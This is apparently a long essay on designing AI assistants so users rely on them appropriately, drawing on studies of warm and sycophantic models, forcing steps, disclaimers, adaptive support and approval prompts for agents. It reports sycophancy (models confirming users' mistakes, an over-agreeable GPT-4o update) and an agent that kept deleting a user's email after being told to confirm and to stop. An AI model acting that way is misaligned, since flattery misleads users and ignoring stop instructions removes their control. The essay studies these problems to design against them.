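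The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points for the increase in error rate, well above the 7-point average for plain questions. Still, 7 points is a substantial increase, because the original models made errors on only 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. In one example from the preprint, a warm model opened by saying how glad it was that the user had asked, then told them that many vegetarian foods sold in stores can contain hidden meat.

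Several checks suggest that warmth caused the errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, the models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and math, so they hadn't simply become less capable. Warm replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference in error rates.

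Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the trade-off from people, who often soften the truth to be kind. Companies with more elaborate training methods may be able to avoid it. The five models they tested are also now old.

The two effects can add up. Suppose a tool answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a user accepts 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones when the wording is neutral. Suppose also that warm wording doubles her odds of accepting any answer, and that training the tool to be warm adds seven errors.

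| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, neutral wording | 6 | 18 |
| Original model, warm wording | 8 | 10 |
| Less accurate model, neutral wording | 10 | 17 |
| Less accurate model, warm wording | 13 | 9 |

With these invented numbers, friendlier wording alone leads the user to accept about two more wrong answers and eight more right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Lower accuracy does more damage because it replaces right answers with wrong ones.

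### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. An assistant can be sycophantic without sounding friendly, for example by drily confirming a false belief. Naveed and Fain measured sycophancy in the four versions of their model. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. In another, the model read two accounts of the same conflict, one from each side.

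| | Objective | Default | Mildly flattering | Strongly flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still right after the user argued | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Told both sides they were not in the wrong | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, each with one of the four versions. People trusted the objective version less than the default one (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5) and were less satisfied with it (3.76 versus 4.41). They also found it less respectful than any other version, although it had been instructed to be respectful. The flattering versions did not score significantly better than the default.

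The researchers measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so these results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The objective version may also have been blunter, so people may have disliked its tone rather than its disagreement.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effects of tone and agreement separately. They asked 804 people to imagine being the person in a conflict whom most readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. Participants read an AI reply that either supported or criticized their behavior, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Supportive replies raised people's belief that they were in the right by about two points on a seven-point scale and made them less willing to make amends. Style had no significant effect on either measure.

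In another of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those with a supportive AI again felt more in the right than those with a critical one, by about one point, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral version, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Their results also concern moral judgments, and a warm style may matter more for factual questions, where users have less of an opinion to defend.

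Users can fail to notice that a chatbot is agreeing with their mistakes. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students who were new to machine learning used two chatbots to help them fix faulty programs. The chatbots had a similar tone, but one confirmed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. When students expressed a misconception, they relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the other. They also did worse on the task with the agreeable chatbot, yet 71% noticed no difference between the two. The gap between the chatbots is probably larger than it would be with ordinary assistants, because the researchers gave the system the solutions so that it could identify misconceptions.

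Praise may make agreement easier to notice. Sun and Wang had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with an AI that either came around to their view or kept giving both sides. People found a complimentary AI less authentic when it agreed with them (3.55 versus 4.03 out of 7), but a neutral one more authentic when it agreed (4.09 versus 3.71). A plain tone could therefore make undeserved agreement more convincing. The evidence is modest, though, because participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the two versions 4.97 and 4.81 for how complimentary they were.

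Companies can encourage sycophancy by training models on users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. As Bo and colleagues recount, the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Sycophancy may also make people less likely to check an AI's advice with someone they know, who may have relevant experience. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people, one of them lasting three weeks. People who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. By the end, they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family.

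### The case for warmth

Warmth can comfort someone who is in pain or worried, and many people use chatbots partly for that. People rated their sense of human contact at 4.10 out of 7 with Sun and Wang's complimentary AI and 3.56 with the neutral one. A friendly assistant may also be easier to approach for people who are embarrassed by a symptom or intimidated by medical language. Someone afraid of sounding foolish may never mention the numbness in their leg that should send them to a doctor. Warmth might plausibly help people raise such concerns, but these experiments didn't test that.

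Users who find a correction disrespectful may reject it or switch to a more flattering tool, and so get little benefit from the assistant's accuracy. A warm tone could therefore reduce underreliance, as long as the assistant still makes the correction.

### Choosing a manner

A company could use a neutral tone by default for factual questions and a warmer one for personal conversations. Cold training did little or no harm to accuracy in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, so a neutral tone is fairly safe for facts. But many messages are both factual and personal. A user might write that she is miserable and thinks traction will fix her back. Models trained to be warm did especially badly on such messages, which combined an emotion with a wrong belief. Their error rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than the original models'.

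Another option is to let users choose a style, as ChatGPT does with its personality settings. This suits both people who want comfort and those who find it irritating, but users can't see whether a style makes the answers less accurate. Even without training, instructions to be warm lowered accuracy by up to 14 points in one of Ibrahim and colleagues' models when users stated wrong beliefs, although the effect varied. A company could ask the assistant the same questions in every style, with and without a user's mistaken opinion, and offer only the styles in which the answers stay the same.

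The most promising choice is to control confidence separately from friendliness. The assistant could first decide what to claim and how confidently, then add a friendly opening that changes neither. It might tell a woman who asks about traction, "That sounds miserable, and traction is a reasonable thing to ask about. Reviews of the research haven't found that it helps." An enthusiastic "Absolutely!" would break this separation because it sounds both friendly and certain. "I'm not sure" might also break it, since first-person hedges can make people warier of the whole system.

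Ibrahim and colleagues used a similar rewriting step to prepare their training data, and they compared a sample of 50 rewritten replies with the originals. The errors they measured appeared after they trained models on the rewritten replies. Rewriting each answer as the assistant produces it may therefore be safer than training the model to be warm, but they didn't test this.

Companies can also measure friendliness and agreement separately. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire that scores uncritical agreement, excessive flattery and excitement separately. When users rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy, the differences were very large for agreement and flattery but only moderate for excitement. A company could use these scores to check that a livelier assistant doesn't also agree more readily. The company would still need to test the assistant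 on questions with known answers, because most of the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment didn't notice when a chatbot agreed with their mistakes.

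## Warnings, pauses and steps that make users think first

Users can read an AI's answer, including its hedges and links, and immediately accept it. Some interfaces try to prevent this by warning users, making them wait or giving them something to do first. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes users think before they can accept an output. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors reconsider their first impression of a case.

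| Device | What the woman with back pain would see | Thinking it should provoke |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | A line under every answer warning that the assistant can make mistakes | Asking whether this answer needs a check |
| Delay | An answer that takes 30 seconds to appear, or that she can't act on for 10 | Forming her own guess, or rereading the answer |
| Answering first | A box asking whether she thinks acupuncture would help | Comparing her reasons with the assistant's |
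| Hints | The evidence from trials, without a yes or no | Drawing the conclusion herself |
| Approval | A request to confirm before the assistant books a course | Deciding whether she wants the booking and could cancel it |

Users can easily ignore a disclaimer. Pauses and steps that make them think first take up time even when the assistant is right, so these need to help users catch enough errors to be worth the time.

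### Waiting, asking and answering first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three steps meant to make people think about an AI's advice. They started from the theory that people mostly use mental shortcuts because careful thought takes effort. People decide whether to follow an AI based on a general impression of how good it is, rather than by weighing each of its explanations.

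In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate with something similar in flavor but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. The table combines the results for these three forcing steps. Its fourth row is calculated from the published averages.

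| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Would like to use the system often, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

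The forcing steps reduced overreliance, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve, apparently because people with forcing steps also rejected some good advice. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would pick the right ingredient for about 63% of meals, compared with 66% for people who saw the advice at once. By this rough calculation, the forcing steps help only if the AI is right less than about 80% of the time. The three steps didn't differ significantly, so it isn't clear from this experiment which is best.

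Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The evidence for this trade-off is mixed. People found the forcing steps more complex, but their slightly lower trust in the system and willingness to use it could be due to chance. The trade-off is clearer in the correlations, where people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like it less. Some of that may be good judgment, because a person who catches an AI's mistakes has a reason to trust it less.

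Forcing steps may also help most the people who already enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call Need for Cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait in their participants. When the AI was wrong, the steps helped both high and low scorers find the right ingredient. But only high scorers clearly improved at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. Their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while low scorers' rate went from 3% to 6%.

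### Disclaimers, highlighting and hints

In a later experiment, *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested lighter interventions with a language model. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law school entrance test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions wrong half the time, and the advice on the jars ranged from far too low to far too high.

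One group saw only the advice. A second also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information because the assistant might not know their full situation. A third saw the advice with its less probable words in red or pink. The fourth got hints, which the researchers called an implicit answer. A hint was either an argument that supported one option without naming it or a calculation without its last step.

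The table covers cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, it counts any move toward the advice.

| | Advice only | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: switched to right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Logic: switched to wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Jars: moved toward helpful advice | 91% | 91% | 93% | 67% |
| Jars: moved toward unhelpful advice | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57% |

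All three devices reduced overreliance on at least some measures, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing how often people followed helpful advice by how often they followed unhelpful advice. Only the disclaimer significantly raised this ratio, from 1.17 to 1.62, and only on the logic questions. On the jars, hints made people ignore good and bad advice alike. When the researchers counted people as following advice only if they moved more than halfway toward it, people with hints followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often, 45% of the time.

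The disclaimer's benefit is uncertain because it was the only significant result among 12 comparisons of this ratio, and a difference that large would turn up by chance in about one comparison in 25. Hints produced nearly the same ratio on the logic questions (1.54), but that result was not significant. None of the devices clearly changed the accuracy of people's final answers. Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer added just enough friction to interrupt a habit, and that completing the calculation for the jars took more effort than the advice seemed worth. People with hints did spend much longer on the advice than people who saw it in full.

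The balance would be worse with a more accurate AI. Participants got 36% of the logic questions right alone. Suppose the AI were right on 90 of 100 such questions and its mistakes were unrelated to the user's. The user would be wrong and the AI right on about 58 questions, and the user would be right where the AI was wrong on about four. At the rates in the table, hints would make the user lose about five right answers and save less than one. Highlighting would make the user lose about eight.

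People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had made the right choice. On the logic questions, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they had chosen well. The disclaimer helped a little here too. People who switched to a wrong answer from the AI gained less confidence if they had seen the disclaimer.

Everyone in this experiment had already answered alone, a step that itself makes people think first. A disclaimer may therefore work differently for someone who asks about her back and reads the reply without first answering herself.

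Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarizes older research in which few people read the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit. An identical disclaimer under every answer will probably become just as easy to overlook, and it doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. Bo and colleagues suggest working disclaimers into the conversation or showing them only where errors are especially likely.

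Some evidence supports putting disclaimers within a conversation. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, gave university students a chatbot tutor for an assignment and found that disclaimers in its replies may have reduced overreliance on wrong advice. But the study covered only one assignment, and people might see such disclaimers every day for years.

### Questions about the AI's plan

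For longer tasks, an AI tool may write a plan before drafting so that the user can check its approach. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested steps that make users think about such plans. The 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews. Three of the plans had a planted flaw: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps.

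One group had to pick a step in each plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another had to name the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the flaw.

People who answered the question about assumptions missed the fewest flaws, and those who answered the what-if question missed the most. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. However, the assumptions group missed significantly fewer flaws than the what-if group, but not significantly fewer than the people who clicked "Proceed". The two question groups may have differed because the what-if question distracted people, not because the assumptions question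 helped them.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, found the opposite. The odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people asked the assumptions question as for people asked no question. Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment is weak evidence that either question helps.

Participants rated the version where they answered both questions as the most helpful, although it didn't clearly improve their feedback. In separate interviews with 12 people, Ghosh and colleagues saw that the questions led people back to source documents and to steps in the plan they had skipped. But one person said the what-if question interrupted their thinking. The assistant that taught searchers to evaluate sources had a similar drawback, since people spent time talking to it that they could have spent reading.

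### Questions that make people check less

Some extra steps don't encourage scrutiny. Assistants increasingly ask what the user wants before they answer, which can make the answer more relevant. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how these questions affected 180 people who used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Each person made three decisions with stated requirements, and in two of them the assistant's recommendation broke one requirement. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing each recommendation.

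Those participants felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the ones with errors. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

People were especially likely to accept an error close to the subject of a question the assistant had asked. In one decision, users were buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether they wanted to install it themselves or have someone do it. If the recommendation followed their preference but missed the deadline, they were more likely to accept it than if the mistake concerned something the assistant hadn't asked about. Zheng and colleagues had expected that a question might instead make people check its subject more closely.

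An assistant that asks the woman how long her back has hurt may therefore give her a better answer and make her less likely to check it. This could be reasonable if the questions prevent more errors than she would have caught. But a designer can't assume that a question makes people think critically just because it takes effort to answer. Zheng and colleagues' questions made people think about their own preferences, while Ghosh and colleagues' were about possible weaknesses in the AI's work.

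### Support that adapts to the user's trust

A forcing step slows down users who were already careful, and it can make skeptical users reject good advice even more often. Adaptive support is meant to avoid these problems by giving different users different help. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), an assistant adapts to how much the user trusts it at that moment.

Each participant solved 30 problems. Medical doctors made diagnoses, and the other participants answered science questions. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors and the AI disagreed, the doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

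The assistant then stepped in only at the extremes:

- **Trust of 4 or below:** It gave a supporting explanation, three or four sentences in favor of its answer.
- **Trust of 9 or 10:** It gave a counter-explanation, one or two reasons its answer might be wrong. In another version, users had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the answer before they could decide.

Srinivasan and Thomason added together the share of right advice that people rejected and the share of wrong advice they accepted. Supporting explanations reduced this total by 9% to 38% when trust was low, and counter-explanations reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. The often-quoted "up to 38%" is therefore the best of several results, and it covers only disagreements when trust was low. Part of that reduction may come from a delay, because users who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding.

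Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well and sometimes did harm. Showing supporting explanations on every problem made the doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop trusting explanations after seeing many misleading ones, and look less closely at a counter-explanation if one always appears.

The timing of a pause also mattered. When trust was high, a pause after the answer reduced overreliance. That pause came with a request to consider the advice carefully, so the wait alone may not explain the effect. When trust was low, a 10-second message before the answer saying that the AI was thinking made no real difference.

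The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1, in its small 8-billion-parameter version.

| Science questions, when user and model disagreed | Same help for everyone | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice, trust low | 65% | 44% |
| Accepted wrong advice, trust high | 56% | 42% |
| Final answer correct, trust low or high | 58% | 68% |

These experiments had only 20 to 30 people in each group. Participants also learned after every problem whether the AI had been right, which is hard to match in everyday use, so they could adjust their trust to its performance.

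Participants also reported their trust 30 times, which few people would do for a search tool. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate trust from session data, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The estimates correlated with participants' reports at 0.25 to 0.51, depending on the method, and were poor at detecting the moments of high or low trust when the assistant should step in.

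A user who rates her trust in an excellent tool 10 out of 10 may be right, and counter-explanations could then lead her to reject good answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future versions compare trust with the tool's actual accuracy. They also warn that companies could use estimates of trust to manipulate people. An assistant that detects a user's doubt could make a stronger case for its answer whether or not the answer is right. They recommend telling users that the assistant is estimating their trust.

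### Signs of overreliance in clicks and keystrokes

An assistant might not need to ask users about trust if it could detect overreliance from how they work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival items, summarize an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave plausible false information and stuck to it when participants objected. The researchers scored overreliance by how much the false information affected the finished work.

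A browser extension recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, key presses, copying and pasting. Software then sorted short stretches of activity into groups, and the researchers interpreted the groups associated with high or low overreliance. They describe five patterns:

| Behavior | People who relied too much | People who relied less |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Pasted whole paragraphs five or six times a minute and didn't edit them | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
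| Starting the task | Didn't show the early reading pattern | Read the instructions or article carefully first |
| Consulting the chatbot | Went back to it for each item they ranked | Read its answer once, then ranked the items themselves |
| Moving around the page | Scrolled quickly to large sections and moved long blocks of text | Went to particular sentences and changed them |
| Hesitating | Paused, typed and retyped a question, then accepted the chatbot's answer | Didn't show this pattern |

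The last pattern is the most surprising, because pausing to ask a follow-up question looks careful. One participant said they had told the chatbot why they disagreed, and it had convinced them.

These patterns can't yet replace asking people about their trust. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data for a predictive model. Some patterns come from very few people (nine for hesitation), and only 18 of the 154 groups of activity the software initially found were clearly linked to high or low overreliance. The 15-minute time limit may also have encouraged copying, and people with little interest in the task might have copied from any source.

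A more basic problem is that the chatbot gave everyone false information, so people who copied its answers without checking counted as overreliant. With a chatbot that is usually right, copying without checking would often be efficient. Clicks and keystrokes may show that a user is accepting answers without much thought, but they can't show that the answers are wrong. To detect overreliance, an assistant would have to combine them with an estimate of its own accuracy.

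An assistant would also have few of these signals in an ordinary search. The woman with back pain has nothing to paste or edit, so the assistant could observe little more than how long she reads, how she scrolls and whether she opens a link.

This kind of logging could intrude considerably on users' privacy. The extension mostly recorded amounts, such as the length of copied text and the number of key presses, but it tracked activity on the task page as well as in the chat window. The researchers also examined questions that people had typed. On a health question, a similar log could show which symptoms a user lingered over and what they deleted before sending. A trust rating reveals much less, and users know when they are giving one. The patterns in the study came from stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, so a system could reduce the risk by analyzing activity on the user's own device and discarding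 the log after a minute.

### Approval before an assistant acts

Assistants that send email, buy things or delete files can cause harm before the user has read anything, so developers often make them ask for permission first. Developers have to build this step into the software rather than rely on an instruction to the assistant. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

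Even when users must approve an assistant's actions, the effectiveness of that step depends on what they approve. Yan had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. The table shows how often they allowed the seven extra ones. Yan didn't sort the actions by whether a user could undo them, so the middle column is only a rough judgment.

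| Action nobody had requested | Could the user undo it? | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | No, but it does little harm | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | Perhaps, with a refund | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | Perhaps, with a refund | 32% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | No | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | No | 35% |
| Read private messages | No | 35% |
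| Post publicly that the user is traveling | Only until someone sees it | 21% |

Overall, these participants approved 40% of the unrequested actions, or 32% excluding the harmless phone call. They were no more careful about a permanent deletion than about a $12 purchase. Some approvals may have been sensible, since a traveler might want insurance she hadn't thought to request. The day was also simulated, so none of the participants' own money or files were at stake.

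Yan tested two ways to reduce the number of approval requests. In one group, an AI reviewer automatically allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user. People in this group approved 46% of the actions they hadn't asked for, so fewer requests didn't make them more selective, at least over a single short session.

A third group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. In this group, 60% of the unrequested actions went through, mostly because people approved them when asked. Some people joined this group after the random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison with the other groups less certain. Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so a company couldn't rely on that feeling as evidence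 that users were protected.

Approval habits also change with use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, an assistant that writes and runs programs. New users let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for at least 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the same study. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

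The figures don't show whether users stepped in at the right moments, or why they stopped approving each step. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the rise may come from people changing the settings to suit themselves (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026). Fatigue could be another reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An assistant that learned from past approvals to ask less often could treat approvals given out of fatigue as permission to skip future requests.

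*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, showing a technical command rather than its effect on the files.

Programmers can often restore an earlier version of their work, so automatic approval may be a reasonable risk for them. It is much riskier when an assistant sends email, because the user can't take back a message once the recipient has read it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes sorting actions by how much harm they could do and whether the user can undo them. The software would block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones and ask the user about the rest. For example, an assistant could look up acupuncture clinics without asking, but it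 would need approval before paying for a course of treatment the user can't cancel.

The request itself can also show what is at stake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends describing the action in plain language and marking it green if the user can easily undo it, yellow if undoing it would be hard and red if it would be impossible. If the user doesn't respond, the assistant should wait. But such labels may not be enough. Yan's requests were already in plain language, and about a third of the people who reviewed every action still approved the permanent deletion. Making more actions reversible may be safer, for example by moving files to the trash or holding an email for a few minutes before sending it, so that a careless approval does less damage.

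## Turning the findings into a design

A design team has to choose among these features based on the tool, its users and the harm its errors could do. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* sets out a procedure for tools that draw on a reliable source of information. Microsoft counts web search results as a reliable source, but they may not be for a question about back pain, since a search for a treatment can return ten clinics that sell it.

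A team begins by estimating the risk:

1. It lists the mistakes the tool makes, including omissions, and works out how often each occurs and how easily users would notice it. Frequent mistakes reach more users, but rare ones may be harder to catch.
2. It works out what would happen if users accepted those mistakes in each use of the product. Microsoft suggests imagining the news headline, such as one about a company that lost millions by relying on faulty AI data.
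3. It identifies the users most at risk, who include people new to the task, people who know little about AI or the subject, and people with a lot of trust in AI.

The team then designs features to meet three goals and tests them with users. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, a talk on the company's internal research, Vorvoreanu describes the problem behind each goal. The last column of the table is based on the experiments in earlier sections.

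| Goal | Problem behind it | Suggested features | Support from experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give users a realistic picture of the tool | People think of generative AI as ordinary web search | Introductions for new users, disclaimers, messages during a wait | Thin: a video presenting models as word predictors made viewers rely less on inconsistent answers |
| Signal when to check | People aren't inclined to check | Hedges, highlighting, pauses, confirmation steps | Mixed: colored figures helped car shoppers, but shaded words made people agree with right and wrong answers alike |
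| Make checking easier | Checking is hard, and citations make an answer look as rigorous as a research paper | Sources and explanations | Best of the three: drawn routes helped in large mazes, and short passages exposed most wrong facts |

Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) say in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* that they derived the goals from barriers they saw in several studies. Those studies are evidence that the barriers exist, but not that products designed around the goals do better. The risk assessment is based on judgment.

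The advice on testing varies by goal. For the first goal, researchers check whether users find and understand the messages about what the tool can and can't do. For the second, they go through a task step by step as a new user would, looking for places where the user should review the output but is given no reason to. For the third, they measure accuracy, time and satisfaction, and check that the sources are real and that people with disabilities can use them. Microsoft warns that many features can backfire, for example when people trust an answer more just because it has sources.

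Microsoft's stated aim is appropriate reliance, but its questions for teams are almost all about overreliance. A team could follow every step of the procedure and still adopt something like the general warning in the 100-question example, which did more harm than good. Microsoft (2024) also lists first-person hedges among the features that research supports, but the main experiment on them used answers that were wrong half the time.

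### A bundle of cues for older users

In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one fixed set of cues with 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Participants saw screenshots of a chatbot answering two questions, one about a service or travel decision and one about sleep and tiredness. Half saw only the answers. The other half also saw source labels under each answer and a note that it might be incomplete or unsuitable for them. The note advised them to check authoritative sources and consult a professional where appropriate.

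| | Answer only | Answer with cues |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to check, out of 7 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer, out of 7 | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Perceived trustworthiness, out of 7 | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Opened optional source information | 27% | 42% |
| Comprehension, out of 8 | 6.32 | 6.33 |

The cues made people more inclined to check and slightly lowered their trust, without making the answers harder to understand. More than twice as many people had been to college in the group with cues as in the group without them. After the researchers adjusted for education and other characteristics, the difference in how many people opened the source information could have been due to chance.

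These results are weak evidence about appropriate reliance, because all the answers were correct. Yu and colleagues also computed a "trust calibration" score by subtracting intention to check from intention to rely, so anyone who became warier of a correct answer counted as better calibrated. People saw a note with instructions to check, then answered a survey question about whether they would, so the note may have prompted some of them to say yes. The labels had generic names such as "authoritative source A" and led to no real page. Labels like these would be a bad idea in a real product, since even random citations raise trust.

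Microsoft agrees with Yu and colleagues on most of the cues, including sources, expressions of doubt and prompts to check. Microsoft's procedure is broader and helps a team decide where to use them. Yu and colleagues ran a randomized test with people whom designers often overlook, about a third of whom needed help to complete the survey. They tested the cues together, so nobody can tell which one worked.

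### A health question, where an error is costly

Suppose a clinic offers the woman with back pain a $400 course of traction, and she asks an assistant whether it would help. According to research reviews, it would not, and both people and AI summaries do badly when the correct answer is no. In the design below, "untested" marks a choice that goes beyond the experiments.

On **screen 1**, the assistant asks how long the pain has lasted and whether she has numbness or weakness in her legs. It asks because people who saw an AI's reasoning gave less weight to things they knew and the model didn't. If she reports numbness, the assistant tells her to contact a doctor before it discusses traction. This ordering is untested. The assistant asks nothing else, because people who answered questions about their preferences checked the recommendations less. It also doesn't ask her to guess the answer first,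 since that probably does more harm than good when the AI is usually right.

**Screen 2** shows the answer, which might begin, "That sounds miserable. Traction probably won't help, because reviews of the research haven't found a benefit." The answer comes before any links because most people in the small health study were wrong about traction after searching. If the assistant finds no medical review, it puts the links first and its summary below them. This order is untested, but people clicked about as often as usual when Google placed an overview lower down.

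A short passage from the review appears directly under that line because Chapekis and colleagues found that people rarely click on the sources an overview cites. Passages helped people catch more wrong answers than an AI's explanation did, but they also led people to reject more right ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile only when errors have serious consequences.

Two other claims, one about risks and one about other treatments, could change her decision. Each has a link beside it so that she doesn't have to search a list for the right page. If no source gives a number of sessions, the assistant says so instead of supplying one. A final line, which is an untested feature, lists what the answer doesn't cover, such as her other medical conditions. AI Overviews lost accuracy on health questions mostly because of omissions, and Vorvoreanu points out that the usual notice about incorrect content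 doesn't mention omissions.

The assistant shows doubt only beside a claim that there is a specific reason to question, such as a conflict between two reviews, because hedges placed at random would make people less accurate with a tool that is usually right. It doesn't shade individual words to show doubt. Because models trained to be warm made more errors, the assistant limits sympathy to the first sentence and adds it only after settling the medical claims, though this order is untested.

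**Screen 3: the check.** Tapping the passage opens the review at that paragraph, which keeps the check quick enough to be worthwhile even when an error is unlikely. Below the review is the best page that disagrees, with a note on who publishes it and what they sell (untested). This is meant to prepare her for the clinics' websites, since people rarely open search results where the answer is no. The screen doesn't teach her how to judge sources, because fewer people opened any results when they had an assistant that taught this skill.

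**Screen 4: the booking.** The assistant interrupts her only if she asks it to book the course anyway. It then shows the price and refund terms and offers a single session first (untested). It also waits an hour before sending the booking so she can cancel (untested), because people often approve actions they can't undo.

### Two microwaves, where an error is cheap

Now suppose she is choosing between two microwaves that cost $90 and $110. To use invented numbers, say a wrong choice costs her $20, the assistant has a 10% chance of being wrong, and she would catch the error 90% of the time by checking the manufacturers' pages. Checking then saves her $1.80 on average, which is worth about five minutes of her time at $20 an hour. That is enough to justify looking up one measurement, but not spending an evening reading reviews.

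| Screen | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Recommendation | The recommended model comes first, above a table of both models' sizes, capacities and prices | Car shoppers were faster with an AI tool and did as well on ordinary pairs |
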